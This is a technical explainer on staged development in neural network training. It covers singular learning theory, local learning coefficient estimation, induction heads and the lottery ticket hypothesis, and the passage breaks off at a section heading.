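# Developmental stages in neural network training: singular learning theory and the lottery ticket hypothesis

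## Training, loss landscapes and the observation of stages

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the procedure that sets those numbers from data. The average error usually appears to fall smoothly during training, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. But finer measurements often show long periods of little change alternating with shorter ones in which a new ability and new internal structure appear at about the same time. In this field, a developmental stage is the period of training between two plateaus of some tracked quantity. Two bodies of work bear on why stages occur. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, explains them by the geometry of the network's errors. In the lottery ticket view, training finds and strengthens a good small network that was already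 present inside the large one at or near the start.

### How a network trains

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model with about 3 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. At a single position, the loss is 0.69 nats if that probability is one half and 4.6 nats if it is one in a hundred.

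The parameters start as random numbers, and nobody writes rules of grammar or copying into the training procedure. Gradient descent calculates, for each of the 3 million parameters, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of text, which takes less computation but makes the steps noisy. This version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

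Most of the evidence on stages comes from comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Their spacing matters a good deal. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saved thirty checkpoints in each run of one billion tokens, spaced more closely near the beginning. They could not use the public OLMo models because the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already emerged.

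### Minima and saddles

The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible parameter settings. With two parameters, it can be drawn as hilly terrain. The same terms apply to a landscape over 3 million parameters, even though it can't be drawn. Training follows a path that leads mostly downhill. At a minimum, no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. At a saddle, the gradient is also zero, but the loss falls in at least one direction, as the ground does on either side of a mountain pass.

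Suppose that somewhere in the network a useful signal has to pass through two weights in succession, *a* and *b*, so that its strength is their product, and that the loss is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)².

The two slopes are −2b(1 − ab) and −2a(1 − ab). Both vanish at a = b = 0, where the loss is 1. Raising either weight alone from there leaves the loss unchanged, because the product stays at zero, but raising both together lowers it, so the point is a saddle. If gradient descent starts close by, with both weights at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls only from 1.00 to 0.95 in the first fifteen steps, but after another fifteen it is below 0.01. The update rule and learning rate are the same throughout, and the early progress is slow because the slopes near the saddle are tiny.

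The lowest points of this landscape form a curve, because every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and ½. Moving along the curve changes a and b but not the loss. This is a simple case of degeneracy, which singular learning theory measures with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

The two-weight case shows that a plateau followed by a drop needs no special cause, but plateaus in large models may arise differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internals of networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe theoretical work on deep linear networks in which training moves from near one saddle to near the next, and add that the connection to realistic transformers is not yet fully established.

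### Circuits and pruning

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components most relevant here are a transformer's attention heads. At each position in the text, a head "attends" to certain earlier positions, which means it gives them weight and carries information from them to the current position. Heads in the second layer work on the first layer's output.

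The best-known example is the induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the second layer matches the current token against this information, attends to "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Repeating the process continues the phrase. In general, after A B … A, the circuit predicts B for any tokens A and B. A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because a single head computes its attention only from the current token and the token it attends to, and information about what preceded the attended token has to come from an earlier head.

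Pruning means removing weights from a network, usually by training it and then deleting the weights with the smallest absolute values. According to Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruning can remove over 90% of a network's weights without loss of accuracy. Researchers still train the large network first because the small network left after pruning usually performs worse if trained from a new random start. Frankle and Carbin illustrated this by training randomly chosen subnetworks of image classifiers. The sparser the subnetwork, the more slowly it learned and the lower its final accuracy.

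### The emergence of in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest large-scale case of a stage. It followed 34 transformers through training to study in-context learning, which it defined as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. It measured this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a passage and the loss at the 500th.

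In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, where it stayed for the rest of the run. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct token receives, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability late in the passage as early in it. For the large models, this rise took up perhaps 1–2% of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues also tracked each model's losses on 10,000 individual tokens, and its path through this space of losses turned sharply at the same time. The one-layer model never formed induction heads and developed hardly any in-context learning.

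In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models' predictions of single tokens changed in two ways that a copying rule would produce. The models became much better at predicting the final token of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that induction heads and in-context learning might have appeared together because of a common cause. The networks might have been learning something more basic in that window, such as how to combine heads across layers, which then led to both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. The timing data for the large models were also limited to 15 points. Two further experiments therefore provide stronger evidence than the timing. In one, they changed the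 architecture. A head uses vectors called keys to determine where to attend, and they replaced each token's key with a trainable mixture of that key and the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In the other experiment, they removed heads from trained models and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on the induction heads. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and rated the evidence there as correlational.

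Later work fills part of that gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on an artificial sequence task to chance, and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, the task suits copying. Aoyama and colleagues point out that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute few-shot in-context learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, to a different set of heads. The evidence that induction heads form abruptly is stronger than the evidence that they account for most in-context learning in large models.

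The timing also appears to be lawful. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size B (passages per step) and the context size C (tokens per passage) and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. So the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens depends on how the data are presented during training.

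It is harder to establish how abrupt these events are. Barez and colleagues note that some reported jumps disappear under another metric, while others remain even in continuous measures. For example, a test that counts only exactly correct answers can show a jump while the underlying probabilities improve steadily. Averaging can also hide abrupt changes, since many small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. A sharp overall change doesn't require a sharp change in any part of the network. The survey cites *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), which describes a controlled setting where many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their combined effect produced the sudden transition. Gradual internal change also underlies grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

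Researchers were looking for stages in networks long before transformers existed. Jean Piaget had proposed that children's thinking advances by discontinuous stages, and Van Der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development*, used catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden transitions, to test this by looking for signs such as spurts in development and test scores that cluster around two values. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests from the same theory to a network that learned balance-scale problems, where the task is to predict which side of a loaded beam will go down. They found no evidence of stage transitions. The study covered only one type of network and one kind of task, but it is a reason not to assume that training always produces stages.

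### Two accounts and their questions

Singular learning theory asks which region of parameter space Bayesian inference favours as data accumulate. Instead of following a single path through the loss landscape, Bayesian inference produces a posterior, which spreads probability over all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data. In classical statistical models, the posterior narrows around one answer as the data grow. In neural networks, it can jump from a simple region with moderate loss, which holds most of the probability while data are few, to a more complex and more accurate region once there are enough data. Such a jump is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense, whereas Olsson and colleagues observed a phase transition in the training sense, a rapid change during one run. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023)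 conjectured that most training transitions are also Bayesian transitions, reasoning that the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both. They conceded that the status of the idea is unclear, since a single training run resembles a single particle, and physics has no phase transitions of single particles. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) still described the general connection as not yet understood.

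Frankle and Carbin asked why a pruned network that works well is hard to train from scratch. Their answer was that its initial weights matter. When they reset the surviving weights to their exact values from before training, instead of drawing new ones, the small networks learned as well as the full network and at least as fast. They called these subnetworks winning tickets, and the lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that dense, randomly initialized networks contain them. They also suggested that SGD succeeds because it finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, so that large networks train easily because they hold more candidates. This lottery ticket conjecture, which they labelled untested, does not follow from the hypothesis, because a network could contain a trainable subnetwork and still learn in some other way.

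The two accounts are therefore partly compatible. The Bayesian posterior does not depend on where a training run started, and the lottery ticket hypothesis does not address plateaus or when a circuit should form. A network could contain winning tickets and also develop in stages. Hoogland and colleagues even cited pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis in support of their 2023 programme, as evidence that a transition need not involve most of the network. The conflict begins with the conjecture and is about how much of what forms at a stage was already settled at or near initialization.

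## Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

In the two-weight example, the pairs of weights with ab = 1 could not be told apart with any amount of data. Statisticians call such a model singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to cover these models. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) showed how to estimate one of the theory's central quantities in a large network.

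### Singular models

A model is regular if different parameter settings always produce different predictions and any small change to the parameters alters the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small parameter changes, is positive definite at every setting. A model that breaks either condition is singular. For example, a straight line described by its slope and intercept is a regular model, but writing the slope as a product of two weights makes it singular.

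Neural networks break both conditions in many ways. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, distinguish symmetries that hold throughout parameter space from degeneracies that arise only in certain regions or for certain data. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, never changes what the network computes. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, for example by doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, doesn't change it either, because the neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise.

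Local degeneracies depend on the network's current parameters. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. If a ReLU neuron never activates on the data, its outgoing weights have no effect on the output for that data. These local degeneracies are more relevant to developmental stages than the global symmetries, because a network can enter or leave them during training.

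The number of parameters, d, is a sensible measure of a regular model's complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, adds a penalty of (d/2) log n to the misfit on n data points. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) explain that singular models need a different penalty, λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ equals d/2 in regular models and can be far smaller in singular ones. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the version of λ that applies near a particular parameter setting.

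### Volume scaling

Lau and colleagues define the LLC by measuring how much room there is around a minimum. Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution and not just the training sample. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

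The exponent λ is the LLC, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so there is more degeneracy.

With one parameter and loss w², the settings with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Cutting ε a hundredfold shrinks the first interval by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of only about 3.2. For small errors and m = 1, the LLC is also the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the excess loss. That number is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

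With two parameters and loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, which gives λ = 1. This is d/2 for two parameters, the regular value. The loss w₁²w₂² behaves quite differently. It is what the two-weight network would have if the correct signal strength were zero, because (0 − ab)² = a²b². The loss vanishes along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross that narrows along its arms. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

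V(ε) = 2√ε · (2 + log 1/ε).

For small ε the logarithm dominates the constant 2, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. At ε = 0.01 the cross fills about 33% of the square, while the disc for w₁² + w₂² fills less than 1%. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the cross 5.9 times. Without the logarithm the factor would be 10, and the factor for each further hundredfold cut approaches 10 slowly. On one of the arms, away from the crossing point, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1, so the higher multiplicity at the crossing reflects the extra volume where two sets of minima meet.

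### What the Hessian misses

An older way to measure flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum where all the eigenvalues are positive, the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. In a degenerate landscape at least one eigenvalue is zero, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume.

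The examples below show why the local learning coefficient is not always half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Each has two parameters and a minimum at (0, 0).

| Loss | Non-zero Hessian eigenvalues | LLC (λ) | Multiplicity (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The count of eigenvalues would give 1/2 for the second and third rows, whose losses have the same Hessian at the minimum, and zero for the last two. A zero eigenvalue means only that the second-order term vanishes in that direction. The loss may still rise with the fourth power, or the sixth, or not at all, and the LLC depends on which. Counting parameters is worse still, since every row has two and would get the same value.

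Curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian, even though the network computes the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss.

Complexity in this sense can fall as a network gets bigger. Lau and colleagues show that in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no non-linear step between them, the learning coefficient tends to decrease with depth even though the number of parameters rises. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found an extreme case in small networks that use the same two parameters in every layer. With a squaring operation between layers, the exact LLC at the origin fell from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five.

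"Simpler" here means simpler for the given model to implement, which need not match other ideas of simplicity. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table, at w = 0, has an LLC of 1/16, while the identity function, at w = 1, has an LLC of 1/2, because w can move quite far from 0 before the output changes noticeably. They offered this example partly in response to a critic, Joar Skalse, who had argued that a preference for low LLC could not by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. They accept his argument, but suspect that the two kinds of simplicity may be closer in realistic networks, where the weights act more like program code than like a dial between two fixed functions.

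### The estimator

Exact LLCs are hard to obtain because the general method, finding a change of variables that turns the loss into a product of powers near the minimum, is usually impractical. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues always finishes, but it works only for losses that have two parameters and are equivalent to a polynomial. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds at singular points of the set of optimal parameters, because an earlier bound, derived at non-singular points, could be far from known values.

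Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights at random around w* and measuring how much the loss rises. If the minimum is highly degenerate, most disturbances do little harm and the rise is small. To make this precise, they draw the disturbed weights from a localized posterior, a version of the Bayesian posterior concentrated near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second favours weights close to w*.

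β is an inverse temperature. At β = 1, the first term has the same weight as in ordinary Bayesian inference, and smaller values let the samples spread into regions of higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n. Watanabe had shown that at this temperature, n times the average sampled loss matches the leading terms of the free energy, which Bayesian inference uses to rank regions. λ is a coefficient in one of those terms. With a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000.

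The number γ sets the strength of the pull towards w*. Without this pull, the samples could drift along a flat valley into a different part of the landscape. If γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the loss, and the samples reflect the pull instead of the local geometry. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 in difficult cases.

Nobody can draw directly from such a distribution over millions of weights, so the method uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

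Δw = (s/2)·[ −nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + noise,

where s is the step size, ∇L_batch is the gradient on a small random batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance s for each weight. This resembles ordinary SGD with a pull back to the start and deliberate random kicks. Early samples have not yet spread out fully, so the researcher discards them as "burn-in". Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run in their main tests. The estimate is then

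λ̂ = nβ · ( average sampled loss − loss at w* ).

The one-parameter examples show why this recovers the exponent. If we ignore γ and the loss is w², the localized posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). This variance is also the average loss, and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. The samples for w⁴ range much further from the minimum, but the loss is so flat there that its average is lower.

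The estimate multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, so small differences in loss change it a lot. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.01 nats gives an estimate of about 720. The estimate also depends on the shape of the loss at a finite scale. If the loss were w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w², the exact LLC would be 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates extremely close to zero. At nβ = 72,000, the samples would spread too far for that term to have much effect, and the estimate would be close to 1/4. For a real network, this finite-scale value may be more informative than the LLC as defined.

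Watanabe's result concerns a bounded neighbourhood with a hard edge, for which the Gaussian pull is a convenient substitute. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work.

### Checks against known values

The main test of the estimates uses deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. The estimated coefficients closely matched the theoretical values over the whole range. They were accurate both when w* was a known perfect solution and when SGD had to find a minimum first, which is closer to ordinary practice.

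The test was slightly weaker than it looks because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the global minima, while Lau and colleagues evaluated a randomly chosen one, whose true LLC could be higher. They acknowledged this and expected the difference to be small. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this problem by constructing minima whose individual LLCs they could calculate exactly. They also point out that deep linear networks do not contain every form of degeneracy. In these networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. The loss w₁²w₂² fits that rule but w⁴ does not, so success on deep linear networks is little evidence that the estimates are accurate for flatness of the w⁴ type.

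For ordinary networks, there are no exact LLC values to compare the estimates with. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with lower estimated LLCs and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. This is what one would expect if the estimates track complexity. It is better evidence for using the estimates to compare similar networks than for the accuracy of any particular value.

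### Dependence on the sampler

The step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples don't spread far enough in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or fails. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They also found that each size of network needs its own settings.

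Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how much this matters. They compared five samplers on deep linear networks: plain SGLD, two variants that adapt the step size to each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum. They used networks with up to about 100 million parameters for the most degenerate minima, and up to about 10,000 for more typical ones, where the exact calculation takes much more computation.

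Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But in the 10-million-parameter class, many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD's average error was near zero. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range and more often ranked pairs of networks in the right order, which is what matters for tracking changes during training. In the smaller networks used to compare the two types of minimum, SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate points but was accurate at typical ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain.

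They prefer RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates become absurd or the calculation breaks down, whereas SGLD can return a wrong but plausible number. When they tracked individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer during training, only RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves. This is evidence that its estimates are stable, but their accuracy couldn't be checked because the true values are unknown.

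The exact two-parameter results are less encouraging for SGLD. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared its estimates with the true LLC in twelve configurations of their small networks, and every estimate was too low. In the series with the squaring operation, the error grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five. SGLD also ranked some networks in the wrong order, giving estimates of 0.081 and 0.093 for two networks with true LLCs of 0.188 and 0.150.

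Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout, which Lau and colleagues advise against. With a step size of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the sampler's random noise alone would move a weight only about 0.3 from its starting point, probably too little to reach the edge of the flat region in the deepest networks. Better settings might therefore shrink the errors considerably. But a researcher studying a transformer has no exact answer to check against, so poor settings would be harder to detect. The errors were also largest where the degeneracy was greatest.

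No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge in degenerate landscapes. Existing proofs generally require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the gradient grows with the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider why local sampling succeeds in such cases an open theoretical problem.

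### Use away from minima

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler can then find weights with lower loss than its starting point, which makes the estimate negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works this out for a loss that is simply a straight slope with gradient g. The samples slide downhill until the pull towards w* balances the slope, and the estimator gives

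λ̂ = −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ.

A volume exponent cannot be negative, so this number measures the slope and the strength of the pull, with no contribution from degeneracy.

The usual defense of LLC estimates is that studies of training need relative values more than absolute ones. If the sampler settings stay fixed, a change in the estimate can still mark a change in the network. Hoogland and colleagues' LLC curves for transformers rely on such comparisons. This defense is reasonable where the error stays roughly constant, but the slope term changes because gradients generally shrink as training settles. A rising curve may partly reflect these smaller gradients.

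Toru Imai proposed an alternative in 2019 that does not use the starting loss. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², so adding a constant to every loss does not change the result. For w² and w⁴ it again gives 1/2 and 1/4. On a straight slope it gives the same magnitude as before, but positive. The estimate can no longer be negative, but away from a minimum it still depends on slope as well as degeneracy.

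### Noise from small batches

Small batches make the gradient that moves the sampler noisy, which removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimate is unbiased for large n. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) checks the practical effect by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard method that uses the full-dataset gradient and accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. The two methods agreed on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that gradient noise had little effect on the estimates there, though the network was tiny by current standards.

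The measured losses are noisy too. Most of this noise cancels when the estimator averages the losses. In Imai's version, the noise adds to the variance, which is then multiplied by (nβ)². To correct for this, Cai measures the loss on several independent batches at each sampled setting. Differences between batches at the same setting can only be noise, so Cai uses them to estimate how much the noise adds to the variance and subtracts that amount.

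Cai first tried this on the loss w², with nβ = 10,000 and artificial noise. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83, of which the noise accounted for 6.25. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size. For the product w₁²w₂², the corrected estimate was 0.43, and a direct calculation for the same setting gives 0.42, although λ is 1/2. The shortfall comes mainly from the logarithm that accompanies a multiplicity of 2, whose influence fades very slowly as nβ grows.

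Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. The table gives the averages of five statistics calculated from the same sampling runs.

| Statistic | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, relative to the checkpoint (the usual estimator) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, relative to the lowest loss sampled | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss, relative to the lowest loss sampled at epoch 100 | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
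| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Between epochs 40 and 100, the usual estimator and the corrected variance rose, while the other three statistics fell. At epoch 40, measurement noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, enough to hide the later rise. The corrected variance fell early and rose late in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength.

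This is a serious problem for research that defines stages by plateaus and turning points in an LLC curve, because the choice of statistic can determine whether a turning point appears. Cai's correction doesn't settle which curve is right. It removes noise from the measured losses but leaves the gradient noise in the sampler, and Cai tested it on only one type of network and one dataset. The late rise also disappeared when Cai removed the linear component of the variation in loss. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic tied to a particular pull strength, not as an estimate of the LLC.

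## Why a trade-off between accuracy and degeneracy would produce stages

Singular learning theory explains stages by starting from Bayesian inference, where Watanabe proved the main result, and extending the conclusion to gradient descent, where no comparable proof exists. The argument has four premises:

1. A network's loss landscape contains separate regions that differ both in their lowest loss and in their LLC, where a lower LLC means more degeneracy and a simpler model.
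2. With n training examples, Bayesian inference favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is roughly nL + λ log n.
3. If one region has a lower loss but a higher LLC than another, the posterior concentrates in the simpler region while data are few and moves abruptly to the more accurate one once there are enough.
4. A single run of gradient descent moves between the same regions, also towards lower loss and higher LLC, as its steps pass.

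If all four are true, training should alternate between plateaus and quick transitions, and at each transition the loss should fall and the LLC should rise.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives a simple example of such regions. Near its lowest point, the loss might be a sum of ten squared variables (an LLC of 5), and near a slightly higher minimum, a sum of only eight (an LLC of 4). Bayesian inference then involves a trade-off between the better fit of the first and the greater degeneracy of the second.

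### The free energy formula

A region's share of the posterior depends on all the parameter settings in it, including those that fit the data poorly. The free energy of a region W is

F(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n examples and φ is the prior, which gives the probability of each setting before any data arrive. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F). If two regions differ by 1 in free energy, the lower one holds about 2.7 times as much probability.

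This integral is usually impossible to calculate for a neural network. Watanabe's free energy formula approximates it using the geometry around the region's best point, w*. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give the version for a single region:

F(W) ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + c.

The logarithms are natural. The first term is the total loss on the data at the best point, which grows in proportion to n. The second is a penalty for complexity, where λ is the LLC at that point. The third depends on the multiplicity m. It grows so slowly that most calculations ignore it or treat it as part of the constant c, which also includes the effect of the prior. Dropping the last two terms gives the short form, F ≈ nL + λ log n.

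The second and third terms come from the volume of low-loss settings. A difference of 1/n in average loss between two settings is a difference of 1 in total loss over n examples, which is about the smallest difference we can detect from the data. So the settings that remain plausible are those with an average loss within about 1/n of the best. By the scaling law that defines the LLC, their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

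The formula becomes accurate only as n grows without limit. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the best point lies in the interior of the region, and that the prior is not zero there. The loss should be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The formula also requires relatively finite variance, which means roughly that a setting with nearly the best average loss also has nearly the best loss on most individual examples.

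There is no general rule for how large n must be before the approximation becomes good. Murfet conceded in the interview that unknown smaller terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. The concern is greater for large networks because, according to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the errors at finite n could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

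### When a complex region overtakes a simple one

Suppose region A has λ = 5, while region B has λ = 20 and a loss lower by 0.05 per example. B's advantage in accuracy grows in proportion to n, but the cost of its extra complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. Ignoring the constants, B overtakes A when

0.05n = 15 ln n,

at about n = 2,325. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, where the formula does not apply.)

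| Examples (n) | B's advantage in fit (0.05n) | B's extra complexity cost (15 ln n) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 103.6 | about 10²³ to 1 for A |
| 2,200 | 110.0 | 115.4 | about 230 to 1 for A |
| 2,325 | 116.3 | 116.3 | even |
| 2,450 | 122.5 | 117.1 | about 230 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 250.0 | 127.8 | about 10⁵³ to 1 for B |

The change is abrupt because even a modest difference in free energy makes one region far more probable than the other. B's share of the posterior rises from 1% at about 2,220 examples to 99% at about 2,430, although neither region has changed. The constants can move the crossover without making it less sharp. If B's constant were higher by 3, B would overtake A at about 2,394 examples.

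Some regions never hold most of the posterior. For example, a region M with λ = 15 and a loss 0.02 below A's would lie between A and B in both respects, but it would overtake A only at about n = 4,170, long after B had overtaken both. Chen and colleagues derive the general rule, again ignoring constants, that in a sequence of Bayesian transitions each extra unit of LLC must reduce the loss by less than the one before. M breaks this rule because the step from M to B reduces the loss three times as much per unit of LLC as the step from A to M.

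The sequence of jumps the posterior makes as n grows is called the singular learning process. Regular models have no such process, because their LLC is d/2 everywhere and so the complexity term is the same in every region. In a singular model, the posterior can move several times between quite different solutions, and with enough data it may move between perfect solutions of different complexity.

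### From more examples to more steps

The fourth premise replaces the number of examples with the number of training steps. But a network can train for thousands of steps on a fixed dataset, and its weights change while the posterior for that dataset stays the same. So the free energy formula does not imply that a training run will leave region A after a certain number of steps, even if region B has the lower free energy.

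Murfet acknowledges that this step has no rigorous justification. He regards it as a prediction one might make if the two learning processes are similar enough, and then test by experiment. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) likewise use the singular learning process only as an analogy when they divide transformer training into stages.

There is some reason to expect Bayesian learning and gradient descent to have similar stages. Chen and colleagues point out that the posterior concentrates around certain critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and that gradient descent also slows down near critical points. The same loss landscape can therefore produce both the regions where the posterior concentrates and the plateaus in training. But this argument only concerns where learning pauses. It does not establish that the moves between these places happen in the same order in both processes,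 or that every move possible in one is possible in the other.

### The toy model of superposition

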